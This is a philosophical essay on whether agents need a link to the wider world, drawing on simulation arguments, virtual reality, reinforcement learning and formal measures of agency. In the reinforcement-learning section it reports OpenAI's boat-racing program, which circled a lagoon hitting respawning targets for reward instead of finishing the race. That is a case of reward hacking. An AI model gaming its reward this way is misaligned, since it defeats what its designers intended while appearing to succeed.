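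Bostrom reached this conclusion by counting people. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that survive long enough to build the necessary computers, and let *N* be the average number of these simulations each survivor runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who live in simulations is *fN* / (*fN* + 1). Suppose one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the survivors run a million simulations each. Then *fN* is 1,000, and 1,000 of every 1,001 people live in a simulation. The fraction of people in simulations is small only if *f* or *N* is tiny, which gives the other two possibilities. Bostrom assumed that a computer running the right program would have conscious experiences, whatever its hardware.

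How likely this is doesn't matter here, since even a merely possible agent would refute Premise 1. The argument needs only these steps:

1. If we found out that we had always lived in a simulation, we would still be agents.
2. People in a simulation might never sense or affect anything beyond it.
3. So an agent doesn't have to sense or affect anything beyond the simulation it lives in.

The first step is very plausible. If a woman opened a window this morning and learned this afternoon that she lives in a simulation, she would learn something astonishing about the window, but not that it blew open by itself. The difference between opening a window and having it swing in the wind would be as clear as before.

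Chalmers has developed this idea in the most detail. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003) argues that living in a simulation would mean that physical processes consist of computations, that someone outside our space and time created them, and that our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it. Many people already believe in a creator or a non-physical mind, and some physicists have taken seriously the idea that physical processes consist of computations. None of them concludes that tables don't exist. So people who discovered that they had always lived in a simulation should conclude that tables consist of bits, and go on using them. Hilary Putnam had reached a similar result from his theory of reference, but Chalmers also addresses action directly, and holds that a being in a simulation really does perform actions in its virtual environment.

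The people in the film *The Matrix*, which Chalmers was discussing, are in effect brains in vats. Such a brain never senses anything beyond the simulation, but it is a living organ that somebody has to feed. The example therefore counts against requiring an agent to perceive the wider world, but not against requiring it to exchange material with that world. A counterexample to the second requirement would have to involve people who consist entirely of software. Even they would depend on a running computer, so neither example counts against the trivial requirement that an agent have some causal link to the wider world.

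There is also a gap between the first step and the conclusion, which the first way out of the argument uses. According to Chalmers, if we live in a simulation, what we have always called hands are patterns of bits, and they are real hands. If we don't live in one, the virtual hands in a simulation are not hands. A defender of Premise 1 could likewise say that what we call actions are digital events if we are software, but that digital events of that kind are not actions if we are flesh and blood. The argument would then support no conclusion about the programs on our own computers unless we were simulated too.

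Chalmers rejects this treatment. He doubts that "action" and "friend" can change their meanings as easily as "hair" and "Tucson", so he thinks what the simulated being does is an action in our own sense of the word. He doesn't spell out his reasons, but one possible reason is that "hair" names a kind of stuff whose nature people can discover, while "action" seems to classify events by how they come about. We could say that a visitor from another planet opened the door without checking what the visitor was made of. This puts agency closer to addition than to rain, at least in ordinary usage.

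Another reason to deny that we would be agents in a simulation is that someone else would have arranged everything. Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, compares simulations with a standard example from debates about free will, in which scientists manipulate a man called Plum so that he kills a man called White. In both cases, one party sets the starting conditions and fixed laws then produce the outcome. For example, a programmer who simulates a car crash enters the speed of the car and the friction of the road, and doesn't need to intervene again to make the crash happen. Wen argues that simulated people could be morally responsible, and infers that manipulation need not remove responsibility.

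Wen argues partly that simulators would want responsible inhabitants, because people who can take credit for what they do are better motivated. This argument is weak, since wanting a simulation to have a feature doesn't give it that feature. Wen also largely assumes that simulated people are agents, so the paper can't be used to prove it. The comparison is still helpful, because a simulator who only sets the starting conditions has the same role as the distant past in a deterministic universe. Anyone who denies agency for that reason is objecting to outside causes, not to isolation. A simulator who chose every movement as it happened would be more like the boy pulling the strings on Frankfurt's spider.

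### Could there be people made of software?

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, doubts that the simulated people in the argument could exist. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he objects to the idea of a perfect simulation of a brain because the timing of events in a brain matters, and it is unclear how exact a copy's timing would have to be. He thinks that if a process takes just a millisecond longer, the experience may differ too, even if the person can't notice it.

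Godfrey-Smith bases his positive view on work by Bruno van Swinderen, who studies the brains of flies. Nerve cells send brief pulses to one another, which most computer models copy. Brains also have slower electrical rhythms that extend across many cells. The rhythms make pulses more or less likely, and the pulses alter the rhythms. A small change in when a cell fires may change which group of cells it acts with. A computer could store and update a number for the voltage at each point in the brain, but Godfrey-Smith thinks this would represent the rhythms without producing them. He thinks experience needs an actual version of the process, with the right relations between its parts.

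Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that brains are noisy, so they can't rely on exact timing. A simulated person also doesn't have to be a perfect copy of anyone and only has to be the way some human being might have been. On the rhythms, he replies that the parts of a computer do affect one another, so a simulation can contain a real pattern of oscillation at some level of abstraction. The two philosophers disagree about which level matters for consciousness, and neither claims to have settled it. Chalmers adds that someone who saw a 10 per cent chance that conscious simulated people are possible, and a further 10 per cent chance that anybody makes them in large numbers, would still have to accept a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

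If Godfrey-Smith is right, we could not have turned out to be software, and the argument loses its main support, because its first step relies on how sure we are about ourselves. But he is writing about experience, and a bacterium may act without experiencing anything, so his view leaves open whether a program could be a minimal agent. He also regards brains in vats as too expensive to make in large numbers, but the argument needs only one. One could consistently hold that an agent must contain living tissue but need never perceive anything beyond a simulation.

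His distinction between representing a process and having a version of it is also useful for simple agents. A program that displays a prewritten list of a bacterium's positions in order only represents swimming. In another program, a stored sugar level might control how often the simulated bacterium tumbles, and its movements would determine the next sugar level. If somebody raised the sugar on the left, the bacterium would drift left. This second program contains a version of the regulation that, on some accounts, makes the real bacterium an agent, even though the program contains no sugar.

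### How rich must a world be?

A defender of Premise 1 could accept that simulated people would be agents and say that they would have a wider world. Their simulation might include oceans, cities and billions of other people, and they would be as involved in it as we are in our world. This is a reasonable use of "world", but it changes the premise, which now requires only a sufficiently rich environment and not a link to the physical universe beyond the simulation. The Breakout player would still fail to qualify, because its world is small rather than because it is simulated.

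One difficulty is deciding how much of the world a simulation must include. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation of a single city. A false screen hides the edge, and people who travel past it stop existing until they return with false memories of their trip. Chalmers replies that this is harder than it sounds. If he comes back to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, something must have produced them, and the obvious way is to simulate San Francisco. The same applies to the people he talks to on video calls. He finds it hard to identify a natural stopping point between a simulation that lasts only a moment, before anyone starts remembering things, and one that covers the Earth.

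This reasoning depends on how much human beings remember and whom they talk to. *E. coli* compares present conditions with those of a few seconds ago, so a simulated drop of water with more sugar at one end might include everything it could ever detect. If how rich a world an agent needs depends on the agent, then simple agents can live in very simple worlds, and the sealed game's size no longer rules it out. Otherwise, the defender has to explain why a bacterium's world must contain countless things that make no difference to it.

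Others deny that any simulation could count as a world in the full sense. *The Virtual isn't Real* (Champagne 2026) lists five features of physical reality that no simulation could reproduce. Physical reality involves genuinely causal regularities, is older than any machine, will outlast any machine, supports living bodies in ways that nothing can replace, and so belongs to a different category from artefacts. Age and permanence seem irrelevant to agency, since a sailor can steer a ship that is younger than she is and will sink next year. The point about living bodies is relevant if agents must be alive, as Hans Jonas argued.

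Causation matters more, because an agent has to make things happen. If nothing in a simulated world caused anything else, nothing in it would act. In a game, unlike a cartoon, one event can cause another. If the Breakout player moves its paddle away, the ball goes past. Redrawing a cartoon paddle somewhere else would leave the next frame as it was, because an animator has already drawn it. Most people think a billiard ball can break a window, even though one could say that its atoms do all the causing. The same reasoning could answer the objection that the computer's circuits do the causing in Breakout and the ball does none.

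### Virtual coffee

The dispute about whether virtual things are real has mainly concerned headsets and online worlds. *The Virtual and the Real* (Chalmers 2018) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. His book *Reality+* (2022) gives five criteria for being real: a thing exists, has causal powers, doesn't depend on anyone's mind, is roughly as people believe it to be, and is a genuine example of its kind. A virtual car in a headset can meet the first four, since it is a structure in a computer that affects other structures and the user, and experienced users know what it is. It fails the fifth because it isn't a genuine car. Chalmers thinks meeting four of the five is enough for what he calls virtual realism.

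Fictionalists hold that virtual objects and events are fictions, like those in a novel or a play. Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, argues that the first four marks are too easy to satisfy. Suppose two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and act out an adventure in which Gandalf saves Frodo's life. The people exist, affect each other and don't depend on anybody's mind, and nobody is fooled. Yet no wizard was there and nobody's life was saved. A bystander who says "Gandalf just saved Frodo's life" means that the two people did something that counts as a rescue in the story. Koch understands virtual objects in the same way. If two people's avatars, the figures they control on the screen, sit in a virtual café, a waiter brings them coffee only in the fiction, but the two people really do meet and talk.

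Koch makes a good case that virtual coffee isn't coffee, but it doesn't follow that virtual acts aren't acts of any kind. The person playing Gandalf saves no one, but he does walk across the grass and wave his arms. The Breakout player breaks no bricks, but it does change the state of the game and increase the score. Some virtual activities even seem to be the real thing, since two people who play chess in the virtual café have really played chess.

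Koch also grants Chalmers, for the sake of argument, that the objects in a permanent simulation would be real for people who had always lived there, so this form of fictionalism doesn't undermine the argument from our own case. *The Simulation Hypothesis* by Chalmers reports that Terry Horgan goes further and thinks a brain in a vat would be systematically wrong about its surroundings even if it had never been anywhere else. But people can still act when they are wrong. For example, a man who looks in every drawer for matches that his flatmate has thrown away is still searching for them.

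### Visitors and natives

People enter virtual worlds from outside and leave again. The philosopher J. David Velleman has studied their actions in Second Life, an online world where each user controls an avatar by keyboard and mouse. He thinks that the participant "literally performs fictional actions". When a user says "I went up to the professor after class", the remark is, on his view, only partly make-believe, because the walk is fictional but the user really performs it.

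Velleman's reason is that virtual worlds differ from children's games. A child can turn a pirate ship into a spaceship by announcing it, while a user in Second Life who wants a ship must have the avatar build or buy one. The user can't see round a corner until the avatar turns. Children also make up what their pirates feel, but users explore out of their own curiosity. With practice they stop thinking about the keys, much as a tennis player stops trying to move the racket and just hits the ball. Velleman concludes that users control their avatars directly, through their own beliefs and desires, as they control their bodies.

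This is good evidence that an environment for action need not be physical, as long as it has features that the agent can discover and cannot change at will. But it is no evidence that anything native to such a world can act, because the beliefs and desires belong to the human player. Velleman contrasts avatars with characters controlled by software, some of which can set goals and revise plans without help. He says that these characters tend to come across as clever machines rather than persons. That impression does not show that they aren't agents, since a bacterium doesn't seem like a person either and may still be a minimal agent.

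Natives also have no bodies outside the computer, and many theories of action seem to require such a body. In *Agency and Embodiment*, Himmelreich separates three requirements that people often confuse: that agents perform their actions themselves, that performing an action involves moving one's body, and that this body is biological. He tests them with two men who each want to break the window of a garden shed. Twin Jim throws a stone, while Jim sits still and controls a ball-shooting machine through a device that reads his brain activity.

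Himmelreich reasons that if Twin Jim's breaking the window is an action, so is Jim's, because the two cases differ only in the tool. Every action has an agent, and the machine isn't the agent because it has no mental states, so the agent must be Jim, even though his body didn't move. Himmelreich then drops each requirement. A president can make a statement through a spokesperson, so an agent need not perform its own actions. Jim's case shows that the agent's body need not move. And if a paralysed man could log in to an artificial body and feel and move as if it were his own, he might have a second body that isn't biological. One could object that the president's action was giving the instruction, but Jim's case doesn't depend on that example.

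Himmelreich's argument removes one objection to counting software in a simulated world as an agent, but it leaves open whether anything in the software could count as wanting or believing. He excludes the ball-shooting machine because he assumes that every agent has mental states, not because the machine lacks a body. Someone who thinks that bacteria act without beliefs would reject that assumption.

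### Learning to play in a sealed game

An agent that exists only in a simulated world can learn its behavior through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. This produces a policy, a rule that gives a move for each state of the environment. People write the learning procedure and choose the reward, but they don't write the policy.

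In one common version, the program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it can expect from now on if it makes move *a* in state *s*. After each move it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *s′* is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move available there. The number γ makes later rewards count for a little less, and α sets how big each correction is. The expression in brackets is how much better or worse the last move now looks than the program had expected.

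Suppose a round of simplified Breakout ends with one point as soon as the ball breaks a brick, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at zero. In the first successful round, the last move earns the point, so its estimate rises to 0.5. The move before it earned nothing and led to a state whose estimated value was still zero, so its estimate stays at zero. If the program makes the same two moves in the next round, the earlier one now leads to a state worth 0.5, and its estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The estimate for the last move then rises to 0.75. With enough such rounds, the earlier move's estimate approaches 0.9 and the last move's approaches 1. Credit for the point thus spreads back to the earlier moves that led to it. The program must also make some moves at random, or it might never find better ones.

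A real game has too many states for a table of estimates, so programmers use a neural network to compute the estimates. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave such a network only the screen images, the score and the available moves. On Breakout it averaged about 401 points, compared with about 32 for a professional games tester. It also learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. Once training has started, the procedure needs no data from outside the computer.

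In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that systems of this kind satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. They interact with an environment over time, so their actions affect what they receive next, and they learn from feedback to behave in ways that serve a goal. A program that labels photographs does neither when it is in use, since its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. Butlin also argued that learners that use a model of their environment to compare possible actions before choosing can reasonably be said to act for reasons. None of these conditions requires the environment to be physical.

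Butlin's case is stronger than any similar case for the thermostat. A thermostat closes its switch in the cold because somebody built it that way, whereas the Breakout player moves left in a certain position because moving left in similar positions led to more points. The effects of its past behaviour therefore help explain what it does now. This explanation still holds after engineers switch off the learning, as they often do once a policy is good enough. Similarly, a man who can no longer form new memories can still make tea because he learned how earlier.

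The main objection is that the reward does not give the Breakout player norms of its own, which Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent. A point is no better for the player than a miss. If the programmers reversed the sign of the reward, the player would learn to lose just as well and be no worse off. A defender might reply that learners don't always pursue what their designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, it scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

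The boat shows that a learner's goal can differ from what its designers intended. But the goal still came from a reward that people had written, so the example doesn't show that anything was at stake for the learner. Someone who agrees with Jonas that an agent must have something to lose will therefore remain unconvinced by Butlin, whether or not the game is connected to anything outside it.

### From the simulator to the racecourse

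Policies learned in a simulation sometimes work outside it. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy called Swift to fly a small racing drone through a course of seven gates. Swift practised in a simulator for about 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. It received reward for getting closer to the next gate and keeping the gate in the camera's view, and lost reward for crashing. On the physical drone, other software worked out the drone's position from its camera and motion sensors, and Swift turned this information into commands for thrust and rotation.

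No simulator matches a real drone exactly, because the air around the propellers behaves in complicated ways and the estimates of position contain errors. The researchers therefore recorded flights on the real course, measured how these differed from the simulator's predictions, added the differences to the simulator and trained Swift further. Swift then raced against three human champions and won 15 of the 25 races. Its best time was about half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent's drone, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

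This creates a problem for anyone who would call Swift an agent on the racecourse but not in the simulator. In both places, the same network corrects Swift's course when it drifts and turns it early for the next gate. It would be strange if Swift started to act only when somebody connected it to propellers. Someone could reply that connecting the propellers created an agent, because agency belongs to the whole drone and not to the network. They would then have to explain why the whole simulated drone, with its simulated camera and propellers, is not an agent too. Searle could avoid the problem by denying that Swift acts in either place.

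The race is not evidence that an agent could exist with no history of contact with the wider world. Swift had no contact with that world while it practised, but its simulator contained information about it. The researchers built in what people know about flight and then corrected the simulator with measurements from the actual course. Someone who thinks an agent must be connected to the world, but accepts a past connection as enough, can therefore accept everything that happened. The race also does not show that Swift's internal states were about the real gates before anyone attached it to a real drone. By Daniel Dennett's account, the attachment would have settled which gates those states were about.

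Failure to transfer would have proved little about agency either. A policy trained in a simulated world where gravity pulls sideways might fly skilfully there, but it would crash at once on a real drone. Similarly, a trout's inability to cross a road is no reason to doubt that it acts in the river.

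## Measuring the link between an agent and its environment, 2005 to 2026

### Control in bits

A trout has a good deal of control over where it goes in a river and almost none on a road. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to quantify this kind of control. A system's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions can send to its later sensor readings. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they explained that an organism imprints information on its environment and recaptures it through its sensors.

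The unit is the bit. One bit is what somebody learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such answers, since log₂ 8 = 3. The definition is:

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

Here A is the action and S′ is the sensor reading that follows it. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the reading when the action is unknown, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is the information about the action that reaches the sensors. "Max" means that the calculation uses the way of choosing actions that makes this difference largest. If each action has exactly one result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different readings the system can produce.

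*Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), illustrates the idea with the usual example, a robot on a grid. The robot can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports which square it is on. In the open it can bring about five readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the steps, so only three readings are possible and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Over two moves in the open there are 25 sequences, but many end on the same square, so the robot can finish on only 13 different squares and its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

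With the motors disconnected, every command leads to the same sensor reading, so the score is log₂ 1 = 0. The score is also 0 with the sensor disconnected, even though the robot still moves. Franklin and Graesser's robot in the dark would score 0 for the same reason.

Suppose a box is on the square to the robot's east, and the robot pushes it one square further by stepping into it. After two moves, the robot can still be on any of 13 squares, but on three of them the box may or may not have moved. A robot that senses only its own position scores 3.70 bits, the same as with no box. One that also senses the box can distinguish 16 outcomes and scores exactly 4 bits. If the box is too heavy to push, the robot can reach only 11 squares and scores 3.46 bits, whether or not it senses the box. The box therefore raises the robot's score only if the robot can both move it and sense it. *Why collective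 behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) states the general rule that information counts only if it is both actionable and perceivable.

Chance reduces the score. A simpler robot that can only step left or right scores 1 bit if it always moves as commanded. If it slips to the wrong side one time in ten, its score falls to about 0.53 bits. If it slips half the time, its commands make no difference to where it ends up, and the score is 0. Feedback can raise the score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of the measure in which later actions may depend on what the agent has observed so far. This version never gives a lower score than one in which the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions beforehand.

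These calculations use only a table of how likely each reading is after each action, regardless of what the squares are made of. A program on a simulated grid and a robot on a tiled floor have the same table, provided the robot's wheels don't slip, so both score 2.32 in the open and 1.58 in a corner. If empowerment measures the link between a system and its environment, the program's link is as strong as the robot's.

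But a positive score isn't enough for agency. Three robots in the middle of the floor all score 2.32, even if one is looking for a charging point, one chooses its moves by rolling dice, and one never moves. This is because the score depends on what the best way of choosing could achieve, not on how the robot actually chooses. A lamp switch wired up with a light sensor scores 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose motive for an agent with no particular task, reasoning that it is usually better to have more options. They weren't trying to tell agents from other things. Salge and colleagues compare having more options to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open.

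It is also doubtful that a score of 0 rules out agency. Salge and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the agent's death. The patient who answered questions by imagining tennis couldn't change anything he heard until somebody had analysed the scan. If only his ears count as sensors, his score until then was 0, even though he was alive and answering questions. If his awareness of what he was imagining also counts, his score was at least 1 bit. The formula doesn't determine which score is right, because whoever applies it has to define the actions and sensors first.

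### Information that keeps a thing going

Empowerment does not measure whether a system's influence benefits it. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) tried to measure the information a system needs to keep existing. Two things can carry information about each other even if it makes no difference to either, as a footprint and a boot do. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this syntactic information. They call information semantic, or meaningful, if the system would be less able to keep existing without it.

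Their method is to imagine scrambling the match between a system and its surroundings, and to compare what happens with and without the scrambling:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V, the system's viability, measures how well the system has held together by the end of a chosen period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define it as negative entropy, which is high when the system stays within a small range of states and low when it could be in almost any state, like a rock that has crumbled to dust.

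ΔV is close to zero for a rock. If somebody swapped rocks between fields, about as many would have crumbled a year later as if nobody had touched them. A hurricane is more like a living thing, because it lasts only as long as energy flows through it from warm sea to cold air. But its ΔV is also low, because a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cold air would be doing about as well an hour later. ΔV is higher for a bird that has hidden food for the winter. If the bird were moved to another forest, its memories of the hiding places would be useless, and it would be more likely to starve.

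The amount of semantic information is the least information about its surroundings that the system could keep without becoming less able to survive. Suppose the bird hid its food in one of four hollow trees and remembers which. It also remembers whether it rained that day. Rain and no rain were equally likely, and if it rained, the ground is still wet. The bird then has three bits of information about its surroundings, two about the tree and one about the rain. Scrambling the memory of the rain does no harm, so only two of the three bits are semantic.

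ΔV can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. The bacterium would do better with no information. Negative ΔV thus gives them an account of how a system can be wrong about its surroundings.

They suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, but they leave the details to later work. This is close to what Hans Jonas said about need, but it drops the requirement that a system make its own parts. The thermostat in the mountain hut, which protects its own case from frost by keeping the hut warm, would therefore count as an agent to some degree, because its case would crack sooner if its strip stopped following the room's temperature.

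The measure gives awkward results for some actions. A honeybee that stings a mammal uses what it senses to find its target, and usually dies as a result. Its information has a negative value over that period, so the measure groups the bee with the mutant bacterium, even though the bee did what it set out to do. The sting would count as useful if the measure were applied to the whole colony, but then the agent would be the colony rather than the bee.

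The program that plays Breakout raises another difficulty. It will stay in the computer's memory whether or not it hits the ball, so its information about the ball has no value by this measure. If the programmer decided to delete any player that lost, the same information would suddenly help the program last, even though nobody had changed its code. That may seem too easy a way to create an agent, but the information a bacterium needs also depends on what its surroundings happen to kill.

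The bird's memory bears on the idea that an agent must at least have had past contact with the world. The memory's value comes from an earlier visit to the forest, but it counts only because it still matches the forest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore how a system came about. A bird built by chemists with the right memories would score the same as one that had hidden the food itself.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

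*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Unlike empowerment, this definition concerns how a system comes to behave as it does.

Suppose an installer mistakenly connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the metal strip closes the circuit as usual and keeps it closed as the room gets colder still. The thermostat's actions now have the opposite effect, but its policy hasn't changed, so it fails the test. The householder would soon have it rewired, but that is a reason to call the householder an agent, not the thermostat.

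Suppose someone swaps the left and right controls of a Breakout-playing program that is still learning. In a certain position, it has learned to press left, whose value it estimates at 1, and it estimates the value of pressing right at 0. Each correction moves an estimate halfway towards the latest result. After the swap, pressing left misses the ball and ends the round with no points, so the estimate for left falls to 0.5, and to 0.25 in the next round. If the program then tries right at random and scores a point, the estimate for right rises to 0.5, and the program prefers right from then on. The learner therefore passes the test, and it would also pass in a sealed computer.

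If the engineers had already switched off the learning, the player would keep pressing left and missing. Whether it fails the test depends on what "would adapt" means. It can't adapt now, but if the controls had been reversed during training, it would have learned a different policy. On that more generous reading, the thermostat might pass too, because its designer would have built it differently for an air conditioner. One could reply that the designer, unlike the training, is a separate agent who did the adapting. That distinction is reasonable, though people also choose the training procedure and the reward.

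Bacteria have the same problem. If sugar began to lead to poison, a single *E. coli* would presumably keep swimming towards it until it died. Over many generations, natural selection might produce bacteria that avoided the sugar. So if the test requires the individual to adapt, it may exclude the simplest living things that other theories count as minimal agents.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turned the definition into three conditions for "functional agency". The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They judge that a thermostat meets only the first condition, while a robotic gripper that learns from success and failure meets all three, since it can partly make up for a finger that has become slow to respond. They require a system to find its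 own means to a goal but not to set the goal, so they don't answer the complaint that people assign machines their goals.

The formal version of Kenton and colleagues' test uses a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which affect which. To ordinary variables, such as the position of a paddle, it adds "mechanism variables", which govern how the ordinary ones behave. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the theory doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. The same situation can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two diagrams. This objection is serious for the procedure but less so for the informal idea, since anyone can swap a player's controls and watch what happens.

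In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a test that uses only a system's behaviour. They compare two kinds of description, one of a device that follows a rule for turning inputs into outputs and one of an agent that tries to maximise something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability that the system is one or the other. They tested this on the movements of an object in a simple simulated grid.

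In a made-up example of this reasoning, an object on a grid takes five steps, each bringing it nearer to a lamp due east of it. If the object were a device that moved at random in four directions, the chance of this would be (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. If it were an agent that wanted to reach the lamp and chose the right step 80 per cent of the time, the chance would be 0.8⁵, or about 1 in 3. Someone who initially saw a 1 per cent chance that the object was an agent should now put it at about 77 per cent, and someone who began at 0.1 per cent should put it at about 25 per cent. A device that always goes east would fit the five steps better than either description, so it would help to move the lamp and see whether the object turned.

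The answer is thus a degree of belief that depends on the observer's prior beliefs and on which devices the observer considered. This is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

### Whose boundary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency is relative in some such way. They begin from the conditions in *Defining Agency*, which they rearrange into four, and claim that applying each one takes a commitment that the system itself doesn't supply. Together the four commitments make up a reference frame:

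- A boundary separates the agent from what is outside it. When a person feels the way with a stick, the stick could belong on either side. With a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- A choice of causal variables determines whether the system is the source of its actions. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their own results are relative to the variables in the model.
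- A principle is needed to separate real goals from empty ones. One could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour at all is also ideal for a system whose every outcome is worth zero, so behaviour alone can't reveal a goal.
- A standard for adaptation settles which changes in behaviour count. A player that moves left when the ball is on the left and right when it is on the right is adapting to the ball, or else it is following one unchanging rule.

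Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. They show convincingly that people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may be using different frames. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, a stronger claim that needs more support. An observer could draw many boundaries around a bacterium, but most would be useless for explaining what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that the bacterium builds its own membrane, so at least one boundary doesn't come from an observer.

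Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object in a footnote that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This doesn't quite follow, because a property can be both relative and objective. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. Agency could be similar if the frame determined whether a system has it. However, physicists have exact rules for translating a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has yet supplied any for agency.

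Kagan and colleagues look instead for a condition in the way a system processes information. They distinguish three classes:

- A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory.
- A Class II system has a memory, so past inputs affect its response, but it combines past and present by a fixed rule.
- A Class III system has a rule that changes as a result of its own activity.

A Class III system responds to an input I with R = T[I], apart from random error, and a rule G then uses the response to produce the next T. Kagan and colleagues hold that agency requires Class III, but they don't claim that Class III is enough. Their example of a Class III system is a simulated electrical component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, which few people would call an agent.

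Thermostats fail the paper's test. The paper puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are also on/off devices, in Class II. Class II seems right for a thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because whether the boiler is on at 20 degrees depends on which limit the room reached last. Such a thermostat has a small memory, but its rule never changes.

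This condition also depends on a frame. If one treats the estimates of a Breakout player that is still learning as its rule, the rule changes with experience. But one can also treat the estimates as a memory and the formula that corrects them as the rule. That formula never changes, so the same player is then in Class II. Any Class III system can be redescribed in this way, because G is fixed. Kagan and colleagues could answer that memories usually change quickly and rules slowly, and in simulations they did detect a slow drift in their adjusting component that was absent from an ordinary one. Someone would still have to decide how slowly a component must change to count as a rule.

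The choice of boundary matters most for the claim that machines are cut off from the world. If the boundary surrounds the whole sealed computer, nothing goes in or out during the run except electricity and heat. On nearly any of these definitions, the computer is then not an agent, because it has nothing to sense or act on. If the boundary surrounds only the playing program, the rest of the computer becomes an environment full of things to respond to. Someone who says the computer is isolated and someone who says the player is an agent may therefore both be right, because they are talking about different systems. Similarly, a brain in a vat interacts constantly with its computer, even though the two together interact with nothing else.

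### An environment or the wider world?

Each of these definitions requires something outside the system, but they differ in what it has to do.

| Definition | What must be outside the system | Must it be the wider world? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (Klyubin and colleagues) | Something that carries the effects of actions back to the sensors | No |
| Semantic information (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | Surroundings that the system has information about, and that affect how long it lasts | No, in its general form |
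| Adapting a policy (Kenton and colleagues) | A world that the system's actions influence | No |
| Functional agency (Miehling and colleagues) | A source of information in which actions have outcomes | No |
| Agents and devices (Orseau and colleagues) | A source of inputs and a place for outputs to go | No |
| Agency in a frame (Abel and colleagues) | Whatever the chosen boundary leaves out | No |
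| Class III (Kagan and colleagues) | A source of inputs | No |

Miehling and colleagues define the environment of an AI system as everything external to it, which would include the wider world, but their three conditions don't require the system to sense or affect all of it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert write about physical systems and connect their measure to the physics of heat and energy. But they add in a footnote that much of the approach applies to any dynamical system, meaning anything whose state changes over time by some rule, which would include a simulated bird that had hidden simulated seeds.

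The agreement in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of these researchers work with computer models, so a definition that excluded simulated agents would have been of little use to them. They didn't consider and reject a requirement that agents be connected to the wider world. Their work does show that influencing an environment, depending on it and adapting to it can be defined precisely without mentioning the physical universe. Anyone who thinks a connection to the wider world is also necessary has to say what these definitions leave out.

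### Inside the environment

All these definitions start by drawing a line between the agent and its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask what happens when the agent is part of the environment, as every physical agent is. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and is made of the same materials as the rest of it.

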